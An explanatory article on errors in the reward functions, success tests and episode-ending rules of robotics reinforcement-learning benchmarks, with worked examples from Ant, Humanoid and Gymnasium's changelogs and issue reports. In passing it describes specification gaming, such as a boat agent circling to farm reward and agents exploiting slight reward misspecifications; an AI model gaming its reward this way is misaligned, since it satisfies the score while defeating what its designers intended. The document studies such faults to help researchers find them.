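# Errors in the hand-written reward functions of robotics benchmarks

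## What a benchmark reward function is and what counts as an error in it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself to score higher. Robotics researchers test new learning methods mainly in simulation, on public sets of tasks called benchmarks, so that laboratories can compare scores. Each task's score comes from a reward function, usually a few lines of code that an expert wrote by hand. Many of these functions have contained errors, and some went uncorrected for years while researchers published results obtained with the faulty functions.

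### Agents, rewards and episodes

The learning program, or agent, works in time steps. At each step it receives a description of the simulated world's state, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints, and picks an action, such as a set of motor torques. The simulator computes the next state, and the reward function turns the outcome into a single number, the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, which today is nearly always a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end, and the return is the sum of its rewards, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard definition of the goal of training, which is to find a policy that maximises the expected return, meaning the average over the chance events of an episode.

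Most algorithms also discount future rewards. They multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. As a rule of thumb, the agent then looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the successor to OpenAI's Gym library, distinguishes two ways an episode can end. It terminates when the robot reaches a state in which it can earn no more reward, such as having fallen or finished the task. It is truncated when the time limit runs out, although the robot could have carried on. An algorithm that estimates future reward should therefore use zero after a termination, but after a truncation it should estimate what the robot would still have earned. The paper gives the example of a racing car about to crash just past the finish line. If the finish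 terminates the episode, the crash does not reduce the agent's reward, and the agent should drive accordingly. If the finish only truncates the episode, the agent learns to drive as though the race went on. An error in the rule for ending episodes can therefore change what an agent learns even when every reward is correct.

### Why designers write dense rewards

A robot's task is often easy to state and measure. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses the example of an arm that should pick up a cube and hold it at a given height for two seconds. The task metric is then the share of attempts that succeed. The obvious reward function would give 1 for a successful hold and 0 otherwise, which is called a sparse reward. But an untrained arm moves more or less at random and may never lift the cube, in which case every reward is zero and the agent has nothing to learn from. *Reward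 Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) notes that the wait for the first nonzero reward can be extremely long. Designers therefore substitute a more informative reward.

The usual substitute is a dense reward, which gives partial credit at every step: some for bringing the gripper near the cube, more for lifting it, more again for holding it. Adding such credit is called shaping. The agent now trains on one quantity while the designer cares about another. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* writes the relation, which goes back to work by Satinder Singh and colleagues in 2009, as

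R* ∈ arg max over R of E[F(A(R))],

where R is a candidate reward function, A(R) is the policy that a learning algorithm A produces when it trains on R, and F is the designer's measure of that policy. The best reward function is the one whose trained policy scores highest on F. Nothing in the formula requires R to resemble F. Nor does F depend on R alone: the algorithm A stands between them, so a reward function can be good for one algorithm and poor for another.

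One well-understood way to shape a reward safely is to pick a function Φ of the state, a "potential" that is higher nearer the goal, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′. Over an episode, the discounted additions cancel in pairs, and what remains depends only on where the episode started and where and when it ended. An agent therefore gains nothing by circling back to an earlier state. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) warn in *Specification gaming* that other shaping terms can change which policy is best. Their example is a boat in a racing game that received extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course. The agent learned to go in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly, instead of finishing the race.

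### A worked example: Ant-v5

Ant is a simulated four-legged robot with a torso and eight motorised joints. Its task is to move forward, in the positive x direction. The Farama Foundation's *Ant* page, the documentation for the current version of the task, Ant-v5, gives a reward with four terms. With default settings the reward for one step is

r = 1 + v − 0.5‖a‖² − 0.0005‖F‖².

The 1 is a survival bonus (healthy_reward in the code) for each step on which the ant is "healthy", meaning that its torso is between 0.2 and 1.0 metres high and every number in its state is finite. The speed v is the torso's forward displacement over the step divided by the step length of 0.05 seconds. The action a is a list of eight torques between −1 and 1, and ‖a‖² is the sum of their squares. F holds the external contact forces as six numbers for each of 13 body parts, with every number clipped to between −1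 and 1. The episode terminates if the ant becomes unhealthy. Otherwise the time limit truncates it after 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds.

The table compares an ant that stands still with its motors off and an ant that runs at 4 metres per second, using half of full torque on every joint. The robot weighs about 911 grams, so each foot of the standing ant carries roughly 2.2 newtons, which clipping reduces to 1. The table counts only these four force entries for the standing ant and assumes twenty entries at the clipping limit for the runner.

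| Term | Standing still | Running at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Survival bonus | 1 | 1 |
| Forward speed | 0 | 0.2 m / 0.05 s = 4 |
| Control cost | 0 | −0.5 × 8 × 0.5² = −1 |
| Contact cost | −0.0005 × 4 = −0.002 | −0.0005 × 20 = −0.01 |
| Reward for the step | 0.998 | 3.99 |

Over a full episode, the standing ant collects 998 and the runner 3,990. The undiscounted sum of the forward term is exactly 20 times the distance covered, which is the task metric, so rocking back and forth earns nothing from this term. The other three terms make the return diverge from distance. An ant that applies full torque to all eight joints loses 4 per step, so it must move faster than 4 metres per second to score higher than an ant that does nothing. The contact penalty is at most 0.039 per step.

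A return of about 1,000 may come from an ant that never moved or from one that ran 50 metres and fell after 250 steps. Discounting changes the comparison: with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, running for only 29 steps and then falling earns the same return as standing for the whole episode. The undiscounted returns, which papers usually report, would be about 116 for running and 998 for standing. Nobody can tell from the formula alone whether these ties are errors, because that depends on whether the designer wanted a fallen runner to score the same as a motionless ant.

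### The benchmarks

Seven families of tasks supply most of the cases that follow.

- The MuJoCo tasks of Gym and Gymnasium, to which Ant belongs, take their name from the physics engine that simulates them. OpenAI brought them out in 2016, and the Farama Foundation, a non-profit, now maintains them. There are eleven, among them Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Humanoid and Pusher, and they have gone through versions numbered 0 to 5. In announcing version 5 the Farama Foundation dated the robot models to about 2012 and put the number of papers using the tasks at hundreds, if not thousands.
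- The DeepMind Control Suite is Google DeepMind's own collection of MuJoCo tasks. Nearly all of its rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step.
- Gymnasium-Robotics, also from the Farama Foundation, has mazes and robot-arm tasks in which the goal can vary from episode to episode. It now houses the old versions 2 and 3 of the MuJoCo tasks as well.
- Meta-World consists of 50 manipulation tasks for a robot arm. Researchers use it to study agents that learn many tasks at once, or learn new ones quickly.
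- ManiSkill is another manipulation benchmark. Its official dense rewards, as Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *RDA*, describe them, typically combine distance-based shaping with a bonus for success.
- Isaac Gym, from the chip maker NVIDIA, runs thousands of copies of a task at once on a graphics processor. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025), for instance, tests machine-written rewards on nine of its original tasks and on twenty two-handed ones.
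- D4RL is a set of recordings for offline learning, where the agent learns from stored experience and never acts during training. Many recordings come from the Gym tasks, and the stored rewards with them.

### What counts as an error

A specification error occurs when a reward function, success test or ending rule ranks behaviours differently from how its designer intended. A success test is the condition in the code that marks a task as done. Some specification errors are also computation errors, in which the designer wrote a sensible formula but the code computes something else.

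We can apply this definition by comparing the returns of the behaviour the designer wanted and the behaviour that appeared. If an agent trained on Ant-v5 stands still, its return is 998, whereas running would have earned 3,990. The reward function ranks the two correctly, and the algorithm failed to find the better one. The reward function would be at fault if standing still earned more. Krakovna and colleagues draw the same distinction. They add that a strong algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight misspecification, while a weaker one misses it and stays closer to the designer's intention. An error in a benchmark can therefore have no effect until algorithms improve enough to exploit it.

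Errors in a reward function matter when a paper concludes that a robot learned to walk, or compares scores from different releases of a benchmark. They are less of a concern if the benchmark is only meant to show which algorithm best maximises a given number, because a loophole is then part of the problem and exploiting it is a sign of skill.

Faults in the robot model or the physics are separate from errors in the reward function. According to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page, the left foot of this two-legged robot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 in versions 2 to 4, while the right foot had 0.9. Version 5 gives both feet 1.9, so the right foot slides less and needs more force to move. The fault changed which movements were possible, but not how the reward function scored them.

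In Pusher, a task in which an arm has to push an object to a goal, the object was lighter than air, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*. The setting responsible may be the one in *Fix for the collision problem in the pusher environment*, a proposed correction to the old Gym code, which quotes a line of the model file with a density of 0.00001 and attributes faulty collisions to it. Air has a density of about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre. The fault caused little trouble until version 3 of the physics engine, with which the task stopped working properly. The maintainers then blocked the old version of the task from running on the new engine and made the object heavier in Pusher-v5. The Farama Foundation's *Pusher* page lists a separate fix for an error in the reward itself. The code had computed distance terms from the state before the physics step instead of after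 it.

Krakovna and colleagues would count some of these physics faults as misspecification too, since they take "task specification" to include the training environment. The narrower definition is more useful here because it shows which line of code to repair and which scores to doubt. The two kinds of fault also require different checks. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) compared 350 pairs of releases across eleven environments by checking whether equations that the physics should satisfy, such as fixed link lengths, still held. It found no evidence of changed dynamics, but it did find that Reacher, an arm task, reports some positions from an out-of-date calculation. This kind of check cannot find a reward that ranks behaviours wrongly, because such a reward breaks no physical law.

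The word "intended" makes this definition hard to apply, because designers seldom write down their intentions in full, and what they do write can conflict. For example, the text of the Pusher page describes one reward term as the distance from the fingertip to the object, but the formula beside it uses the page's symbol for the goal. The best evidence of intention is usually a later correction by the maintainers. The next best is the task's name and documentation.

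The recorded errors fall into these kinds:

- survival bonuses and ending rules that favour the wrong behaviour, such as the bonus that earlier versions of Ant gave to robots that had already fallen;
- terms that compute the wrong quantity, such as a contact cost that stayed at zero;
- locomotion rewards that measure speed and ignore gait, so that on the HumanoidBench tasks a scripted robot can score well while hopping backwards;
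- partial credit that an agent can collect without finishing, and success tests that pass unfinished work, as when an arm meant to stack one toy brick on another flipped the brick over instead;
- reward functions that designers tuned until one algorithm did well, at the expense of others, which is reward overfitting;
- reward functions whose scale or form changed between releases.

A change in reward scale fits the definition of an error only loosely. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change the ranking of behaviours, but it makes old and new scores incomparable and may help or hurt algorithms that are sensitive to reward size.

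### Where errors are on record, and what the record misses

Most of the evidence comes from people who maintain or use the benchmarks. Towers and colleagues explain that, by Gymnasium's convention, any change to a task's behaviour should raise its version number, so the changelogs also serve as a record of faults that the maintainers have acknowledged. For example, the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for Gymnasium-Robotics announce a version 4 of the AntMaze tasks in September 2023, made to correct a fault that a user had reported. Issue trackers, the public pages where users report problems, record faults before they reach the changelogs. One user opened *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, and others replied that they had seen the same problem. In February 2022, JamesKCS reported the fault again in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, citing two earlier reports and a trial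 of ten million random steps. Research papers add cases that researchers came across while working on something else. The more striking cases appear in collections of specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies its objective as written but not as intended. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples by 2020, from robotics and other fields.

Each of these sources favours errors that somebody could see. A cost term that stays at zero is harder to notice than a boat going in circles, because the robot still learns to run. Gou and Lu (2026) measured how poorly learning curves reveal such faults in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*. They corrupted the observations, actions, rewards and episode endings passed between four simulated tasks and the training program. A check that the return had risen by a set amount caught at most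 one run in ten when a fault affected a tenth of the values or fewer, and between 33% and 48% of runs when every value was wrong. When they replaced every reward with zero, the training log for Pendulum, where all rewards are negative, showed a return of 0, the best possible score. These faults lay outside the reward functions, so the percentages do not carry over directly to errors in reward functions, but learning curves are a poor way to find those errors too. Gou and Lu detected faults by comparing records from the task and the training program, which would not help with a faulty reward function because both would record the same wrong number.

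In November 2026, Song, Zhang and colleagues published *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, a direct search for unnoticed errors in the success tests of 142 tasks from three recent manipulation benchmarks (RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo). A language model read each task's instruction and the code of its success test, proposed situations in which the test might not match the instruction, and built them in the simulator. The unmodified test was then run on each situation, and a second model, which saw pictures of the scene but not the code, judged whether the robot had done what it was told. The test gave the predicted result for 183 of the 568 proposals. After the visual check and the removal of duplicates, 61 distinct defects remained, in 49 of the tasks. Forty of them caused a test to accept unfinished work. For example, a robot told to shake a bottle passed by lifting it three centimetres.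 The other 21 caused a test to reject work that satisfied the instruction.

About a third of the tasks had a defect, and researchers were already using these benchmarks to rank systems. An earlier manual audit of a partly different set of benchmarks had listed 22 bugs. Song and colleagues say these defects went unnoticed because designers validate a success test by checking that a scripted expert passes it. The expert always completes the task in one correct way, so the check doesn't cover partial attempts or other ways of finishing. When Song and colleagues rescored the behaviour of published systems with repaired tests, the verdict changed on up to 9.1% of a system's attempts, but the ranking of the systems stayed the same.

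No comparable search exists for dense reward functions, which don't give a yes-or-no result that can be checked against a picture. The number of recorded errors in a benchmark therefore depends heavily on how many people have looked for them. The Gymnasium tasks have a long list of known faults partly because they have thousands of users and their maintainers write changelogs. If a benchmark has a dozen users and an empty issue tracker, we can't tell from its record whether it has fewer errors than the Gymnasium tasks or many more.

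## Survival bonuses and rules for ending an episode

Ant, Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid all give the robot a fixed survival bonus for each step and end the episode when it falls. Together, these rules implicitly reward longer episodes, so an agent may earn more reward by lasting longer than by doing the task well.

### What a constant reward does

An agent receives no reward after an episode terminates, so stopping is always worth zero. It therefore does best to prolong the episode if it can expect positive rewards, and to end it as soon as possible if it can expect only negative ones.

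When all episodes have the same length, adding a constant c to every reward adds the same total to every policy's return, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Episodes of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, all have the same length because no state ends them early, and the task has no survival bonus. In tasks where a fall ends the episode, the size of the constant determines how much speed the robot should give up to stay on its feet.

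Designers often need a constant survival bonus. In Inverted Double Pendulum, the agent pushes a cart to balance one pole on top of another. The Farama Foundation's *Inverted Double Pendulum* page lists a bonus of 10 per step. The task subtracts (y − 2)² and some smaller terms from this bonus, where y is the height of the upper pole's tip in metres. The poles reach 1.2 metres at most, so even perfect balance loses 0.64 per step. Without the bonus, every reward would be negative, and the best policy would be to drop the poles at once. With it, perfect balance yields about 9,360 over 1,000 steps. For the simpler one-pole task, the Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum* page lists only a reward of 1 per upright step. The bonus cannot distort anything there, because the number of upright steps is the task metric.

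A bonus can also be too small. An untrained Ant that draws its eight torques at random between −1 and 1 receives an average control penalty of 0.5 × 8 × ⅓ = 1.33 per step, which is more than its bonus of 1. If it makes no forward progress, its reward averages about −0.33 per step. It can improve its return by using less torque or by ending the episode sooner, but ending sooner does not help it learn to run.

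### Humanoid and the value of standing still

Humanoid is a two-legged robot with 17 joint torques to control. Its goal, according to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page, is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. With default settings the reward for one step in version 5 is

r = 5 + 1.25v − 0.1‖a‖² − contact cost,

where v and a stand for forward speed and torques, as for Ant. No torque can exceed 0.4, so the control cost is at most 0.1 × 17 × 0.4² = 0.27. The figures below leave out the contact cost. The episode terminates when the height of the torso leaves the range from 1 to 2 metres. Otherwise it lasts 1,000 steps of 0.015 seconds, or 15 seconds in all.

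A robot that stands still for the whole episode therefore collects about 5,000 points. To earn as much again from its speed, it has to move at 5 / 1.25 = 4 metres per second, which is a fast run, and cover 60 metres. For Ant, the equivalent speed is one metre per second. It is the same for Hopper, a one-legged robot, under the defaults that the Farama Foundation lists.

A robot that has learned to stand gives up a safe reward of 5,000 when it tries to walk. The table shows how long it must stay upright, on average, for walking to earn as much reward as standing. The figures exclude discounting and control penalties.

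| Forward speed | Reward per step | Steps needed to match standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 6.25 | 800 (12 seconds) |
| 2 m/s | 7.50 | 667 (10 seconds) |
| 4 m/s | 10.00 | 500 (7.5 seconds) |

An early attempt to walk at 1 metre per second that ends in a fall after 100 steps earns 625, an eighth of what standing would earn. Small changes to a standing policy are therefore likely to lower the return, although a very different policy would raise it. Standing still is thus a local optimum, and an algorithm that improves through small changes may never escape it. Discounting makes escape easier. With γ = 0.99, standing has a discounted return of 5 / (1 − 0.99) = 500, and a walker at 1 metre per second that is equally likely to fall at every step needs to stay up for about 400 steps on average to match that.

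It is debatable whether this is a specification error. As with Ant, a full episode of walking earns more reward than a full episode of standing. But standing also earns more than walking at 1 metre per second for ten seconds and then falling, and the stated goal doesn't specify whether a second of balance should earn as much as four metres of walking.

### Training without the bonus

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) describes a training method much simpler than those in common use. The policy has no neural network and computes the torques by multiplying the robot's state by a matrix of weights. The method changes the weights in several random directions, runs episodes with each change and its opposite, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored better. On the tasks with a survival bonus, it ran into this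 local optimum and found policies that stood still for a thousand steps.

Mania and colleagues subtracted the survival bonus from the reward during training and restored it for the final evaluation. Without the bonus, a Humanoid that stands still scores slightly below zero because of the control cost, while one that stumbles forward at 1 metre per second and falls after 30 steps scores about 37 before that cost. The score rises as the Humanoid stumbles for longer, so the search can progress gradually from falling to running. The best Humanoid policies averaged more than 11,500 under the default reward, the highest return in the literature at the time. The bonus can account for at most 5,000 of that, so with the speed weight of version 5, the rest corresponds to at least 5.2 metres per second.

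They suggested that the bonus was probably there to help algorithms with stochastic policies, which add randomness to every action and so keep the robot moving. If so, the designers had chosen a reward that suited one family of algorithms and hindered another. Randomness doesn't always prevent a robot from standing still, however. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained Hopper without discounting, using PPO, a common algorithm with a stochastic policy, and the robot learned to stay in place and collect its bonus. The time limit also interfered with that agent's training, a problem discussed below, so the bonus may not have been the only cause.

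Survival bonuses also made published scores harder to interpret. Researchers often compare algorithms by how many episodes each one needs to reach a certain return. Mania and colleagues cite papers that set this threshold at 2,500 and at 5,280 for Humanoid, and considered neither a meaningful threshold for locomotion. At 5 points per step, a robot can reach 2,500 by standing for 7.5 seconds. It can reach 5,280 by staying upright for the whole episode and moving forward about 3.4 metres, some of which it could cover by toppling over at the end. Their own threshold of 6,000 requires moving forward about 12 metres. Reaching either of the earlier thresholds therefore doesn't prove that a robot walked, though the robots in those papers may well have done so.

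Their comparison with other algorithms uses scores from earlier papers. If those algorithms were trained on the default reward, part of the difference in scores may come from removing the bonus rather than from random search.

### The healthy_reward error

Version 5 of the MuJoCo tasks, released with Gymnasium 1.0 in October 2024, corrected an error in the survival bonus. In the changelogs for Ant, Humanoid and the two pendulum tasks, the maintainers write that earlier versions gave healthy_reward on every step, even if the robot was unhealthy. Under default settings, however, a robot could not lie on the ground and keep collecting the bonus.

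The notes in *2020 01 12 Mujoco* (2020) reproduce the code of Hopper-v3, which gives the survival bonus when the expression "is_healthy or terminate_when_unhealthy" is true. The second term is a user setting that does not depend on the robot's condition. It is on by default, so the robot receives the bonus on every step, including an unhealthy one. But the same setting ends the episode at the first unhealthy step, so the robot receives only one extra bonus per fall. If the user switches the setting off, the episode continues after a fall, but the bonus then depends on is_healthy alone and is given correctly. The same notes contain older code for Walker2d that adds a bonus of 1 before it checks for a fall, which also gives one extra bonus per fall.

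The programmer may have thought the check was unnecessary because, with termination on, a robot whose episode is still running must be healthy. This is true of every step except the last. According to the version 4 documentation on the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, the robot should receive the bonus only for steps on which it is healthy, so omitting the check was a computation error.

Each fall earned an excess reward of 1 in Ant, Hopper and Inverted Pendulum, 5 in Humanoid and 10 in Inverted Double Pendulum. A Humanoid that fell on step 20 received 100 in bonuses instead of 95, while one that stood for 1,000 steps received the correct 5,000. Falling later still earned more than falling earlier. The error could change the ranking of two behaviours only if their returns were within one bonus of each other. For example, a robot could dive forward on the last step without losing that step's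 bonus.

Against this, the Farama Foundation reported in its announcement of version 5 that the correction made learning faster, and referred readers to a GitHub issue for details. One misplaced bonus could plausibly have this effect early in training. Many algorithms learn a value function V(s), an estimate of the discounted reward still to come from state s. After each step they move V(s) towards a target:

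- r, if the episode terminated;
- r + γV(s′), if it continued to state s′.

When value estimates started near zero, a step in the old Humanoid had a target of about 5 whether the robot fell or stayed standing. The first updates therefore contained almost no information that falling was bad, and the targets differed only once the estimates for upright states had risen. In the corrected version, the target is about 0 for a fall and about 5 for a step that leaves the robot standing, from the start. In the old Inverted Pendulum, every reward was 1, so an agent could learn only from some episodes ending sooner than others.

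This explanation is a conjecture. If it is correct, the error affected the speed of early learning more than final scores, where a few points in several thousand make little difference. Comparing published results for versions 4 and 5 cannot show whether it is correct, because version 5 also corrected other reward terms.

MushroomRL, a Python library with its own versions of the tasks, still had the old, uncorrected condition in its Hopper task in July 2026 (*Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.hopper*). The library's Ant task joins the two conditions with "and" instead of "or" (*Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant*). This works by default, but if the user switches termination off, the robot never receives a bonus, whether or not it is healthy.

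| Condition for the bonus | Termination on | Termination off |
|---|---|---|
| healthy **or** termination on | also pays for the step of the fall | correct |
| healthy **and** termination on | correct | never pays |
| healthy | correct | correct |

People can also still train on the older tasks. EnvPool is a library that runs many simulations in parallel, and its task list, *Mujoco (gym)*, includes both version 4 and version 5 of the pendulum task.

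### Time limits mistaken for failure

An episode in which the robot never fell would run forever, so the tasks also have time limits. Until 2022, Gym reported both falls and timeouts with a single flag, "done", and many training programs treated a robot that ran out of time as though it had fallen. They used only the reward r as the target for the last step and left out γV(s′), the discounted estimate of what the robot could still have earned.

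For example, a Humanoid that stands perfectly still earns 5 per step, so with γ = 0.99 its value should be 500. On the step when time runs out, the correct target is 5 + 0.99 × 500 = 500, but the faulty program uses 5. The agent's input does not include the time, and the robot looks the same on every step, so the agent cannot distinguish the last step from the others. With a limit of T steps, one target in T is wrong, and the value estimate settles where V = 5 + γ(1 − 1/T)V.

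| Discount factor γ | Time limit T | Correct value | Value learned | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 500 | 455 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 200 | 500 | 334 | 33% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2,501 | 50% |

The shortfall affects only robots that last until the time limit, so it penalises the better policies. The value estimates for a robot that always falls after 100 steps are correct, because it never reaches the limit. In Walker2d and Humanoid, Pardo and colleagues found that standard PPO at first kept pace with a version that received the remaining time as an input, then levelled off. They attribute this to time-outs becoming more frequent as the robots improved. Where rewards are negative, the estimates are too high instead, because a time-out is treated as the end of any further penalties.

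They also built a small grid in which reaching one corner gives a reward of 50, reaching the opposite corner gives 20, each move subtracts 1, and the episode ends after three steps. An agent that treats time-outs as terminations learns the correct value, 49, for a cell next to the 50-point corner. By their formula, its value is 31.3 two moves away and 19.7 three moves away, while an agent without a time limit would have 47.5 and 46.0. The 19.7 is barely higher than the 19 for a cell next to the 20-point corner. The agent ends up heading for whichever corner is closer, even when it has too little time left to get there.

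The right correction depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If the robot should get as far as it can in a fixed time, the agent needs to know how much time remains, and a value of zero at the end is correct. Pardo and colleagues added the remaining time to PPO's input on 19 control tasks. This improved performance significantly, especially without discounting, where standard PPO often failed. In Hopper, with a limit of 300 steps, the agent learned to leap forward just before the end. That policy is optimal for a fixed time but would work poorly for a robot that has to keep going.

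If the time limit exists only to restart the simulation periodically, the program should keep using r + γV(s′) when time runs out. With this change, a Hopper trained on 200-step episodes (1.6 seconds) learned to hop for at least a million steps, or more than two hours of simulated time.

The mistake affected at least one research finding outside robotics. Many algorithms store past experience in a buffer and learn from it repeatedly. Zhang and Sutton reported in 2017 that a badly chosen buffer size could seriously harm learning. Pardo and colleagues repeated one of their experiments on another grid task and also found that performance fell quickly as the buffer grew. When they corrected the treatment of time-outs, the agent learned much faster and buffer size made almost no difference.

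### Splitting "done" in two

Gym recorded the reason for an ending in a separate field, but many programmers didn't know about it. In July 2022, the maintainers looked at the first four results of a Google search for tutorials on DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm. According to the Farama Foundation, only one of the four, from Google's TensorFlow Agents library, handled time limits correctly. That library's tasks return a discount factor for each step, which is zero after a true termination, so the library does not rely on "done".

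Version 0.26 of Gym replaced "done" with two flags, "terminated" and "truncated", and Gymnasium has kept them. The maintainers had considered less disruptive options, such as a special version of "done" that also contained the reason for the ending, but rejected that one because old programs would have kept running with the mistake in place. Returning two flags broke those programs, so their owners had to look at the line that read "done". Programmers can still combine the flags into a single "done" and misuse it, but that choice is now visible in their code.

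Newer robotics software tends to have a built-in distinction between truncation and termination. In mjlab, a framework for training robots in the MuJoCo simulator, the designer lists each condition that ends an episode and marks which ones are time limits. According to mjlab's *Terminations* page, the framework then reports time limits as truncations and falls as terminations.

In *FIX*, TheWill-Of-D (July 2025) proposed a change to ksim, K-Scale Labs' library for training humanoid robots, arguing that ksim punished robots for reaching the time limit. The code did set the future value to zero at the time limit, but a developer replied that the library already added the estimated future value to the final reward whenever an episode ended without a failure. This gives the correct target as long as the added value is discounted by one step. TheWill-Of-D reported that chaotic movements had disappeared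 in a training run with the change, but the run was unfinished and had no comparison run. The developer suggested a direct comparison, which would be needed to tell whether ksim had the fault.

Some designers now end episodes early on purpose. In *Learning Humanoid Loco-manipulation with Constraints as Terminations*, Leziart, Morisawa and Kanehiro (2026) train a humanoid to walk and handle objects with only a few reward terms, and enforce constraints through random terminations during training. Termination removes the reward the robot would have received afterwards, so it deters violations only while the expected future reward is positive.

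## Reward terms that computed the wrong quantity

The healthy_reward mistake was one of several computation errors in these benchmarks. None of them stopped a program from running, and in most cases the robots still learned, so users usually found the errors by inspecting numbers. The effect on the return ranged from less than one per cent to the loss of the entire reward.

### Contact costs of zero

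Ant and Humanoid subtract a contact cost from the reward, which should discourage hard impacts. In Ant, the cost is 0.0005‖F‖², where F is the vector of contact forces, each clipped to between −1 and 1. MuJoCo stores the contact forces in an array called cfrc_ext. In versions 2 and 3 of the tasks, Gym's code used this array both to compute the cost and to add the forces to the agent's observation.

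Gym's Ant and Humanoid tasks compute their contact cost from an array of contact forces, which MuJoCo filled at every step up to version 1.5. From version 2.0, MuJoCo called the function that fills the array, mj_rnePostConstraint, only if the robot model contained a force sensor that needed it. The array therefore stayed at zero in both tasks, and so did the contact cost. MuJoCo's changelog announced the change and explained that users could still call the function themselves, but nobody had added the call to Gym.

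On 20 June 2019, the user pratikac opened the issue *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* after running the ant with random actions. The last 84 of the 111 numbers in its observation were always zero, even though the ant was touching the ground. Another user, AlexanderGri, found the relevant entry in MuJoCo's changelog and added that Humanoid had the same fault.

Clipping limits how much the error could change the reward. The 84 entries are six numbers for each of 14 bodies, but one of those bodies is the fixed world, whose entries are always zero. If the other 78 all reached the limit at once, the penalty would be 0.0005 × 78 = 0.039 per step, or 39 over a full episode. When JamesKCS ran Ant-v2 for a million random steps on MuJoCo 1.5, which reports the forces correctly, only 54 entries ever differed from zero. That lowers the practical maximum to 0.027 per step, or 27 per episode.

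Good Ant scores are in the thousands. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020), which introduced the TQC learning algorithm, lists best Ant scores of 9,011 for TQC and 7,417 for SAC, an established algorithm. Even the theoretical maximum of 39 is about 0.4% of TQC's score.

The fault in this one array had a negligible effect on the reward but a large effect on the agent's observations. An agent on MuJoCo 2.0 lost the 54 inputs that showed which parts of its body were touching something, and had only the 27 that described its position and speed.

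The amount of reward affected in Humanoid is harder to bound because the Farama Foundation's Humanoid page describes the limit in two ways, which give very different maximums. The formula limits the squared force before weighting it, while the parameter table limits the cost itself.

### A fault that outlasted three reports

Christopher Hesse, who was maintaining Gym, asked whether an older release of mujoco-py, the library that connected Gym to MuJoCo, would solve the problem. AlexanderGri confirmed that it would, since that release required the older engine. He also suggested adding force sensors to the robot models or calling the missing function from Python, either of which would let users keep MuJoCo 2.0. He pointed out that some researchers needed the new engine because the old one could not simulate interactions with deformable objects.

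Hesse decided to stay with the old engine. In November 2019 he wrote that this would affect only people who installed Gym's MuJoCo tasks, and that those tasks "don't really work with mujoco 2.0 anyway". So the maintainers changed the list of required software but not the reward code, and anyone who overrode the requirement still got zeros.

A second report, *Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2*, also ended without a repair. It was about the zeros in the observation, and a maintainer closed it in favour of an older question on that subject. A user, anyboby, objected that contact forces were also part of the reward, and posted a workaround. In anyboby's test, the workaround produced the same rewards as the old engine for the same states. But anyboby could not guarantee a match, and advised anyone who needed to be certain when comparing results with a paper to install the exact versions the paper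 used.

By the third report, in February 2022, the official advice had become contradictory. JamesKCS noted that Gym's instructions were to install MuJoCo 2.1, while the recommended fix for the zeros was to use a version older than 2.0. He also believed that the older engine needed a paid licence, until another user told him that free ones had become available. That user also suggested an experimental copy of Gym as a possible solution, but it still produced zeros.

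Contact forces did not work on a current engine until version 4 of the tasks, released in May 2022, almost three years after the first bug report. The maintainers have never said that versions 2 and 3 are fixed. On its Ant page, the Farama Foundation still advises users of those versions to install a mujoco-py release below 2.0 if they want to report results with contact forces.

### Whether the affected papers can be compared

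In November 2019, the user DanielTakeshi asked in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* whether readers could still trust learning curves from papers that had used MuJoCo 2.0. Another user, tarod13, replied that comparing those curves with results from older engines was pointless, but that comparisons between methods run under the same conditions were still valid. He added that the fault might even make the tasks harder, because the agent received less information.

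DanielTakeshi worried about comparisons that span several papers. If one paper shows algorithm X beating its predecessors on MuJoCo 1.5, and a later paper shows algorithm Y beating X on MuJoCo 2.0, X might still be better than Y on 1.5. A third user objected that this confused two kinds of version number, since Ant-v2 and Ant-v3 each run on either version of MuJoCo. tarod13 agreed and said this was the problem, because the same named task gave the agent different information depending on the MuJoCo version.

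Both sides of this exchange were right about different comparisons. If the later paper's score for X came from a new run on MuJoCo 2.0, the paper's result is sound for an ant that receives no contact information. The result may not hold for an ant that does, because algorithms may differ in how well they handle 84 extra inputs. If the score was copied from the earlier paper, the comparison mixes two tasks. The missing contact cost would change the copied score by at most 39 points, but the effect of the missing inputs can't be calculated from the formula.

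Some researchers avoided the problem by using an older version of MuJoCo. *Controlling Overestimation Bias* warns in an appendix that results from MuJoCo 2.0 are not comparable with earlier work, and it uses MuJoCo 1.5 for all its experiments. The version mattered because the paper compares its scores with ones taken from Mania and colleagues' work on random search. *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) repeats the warning and also uses the older version.

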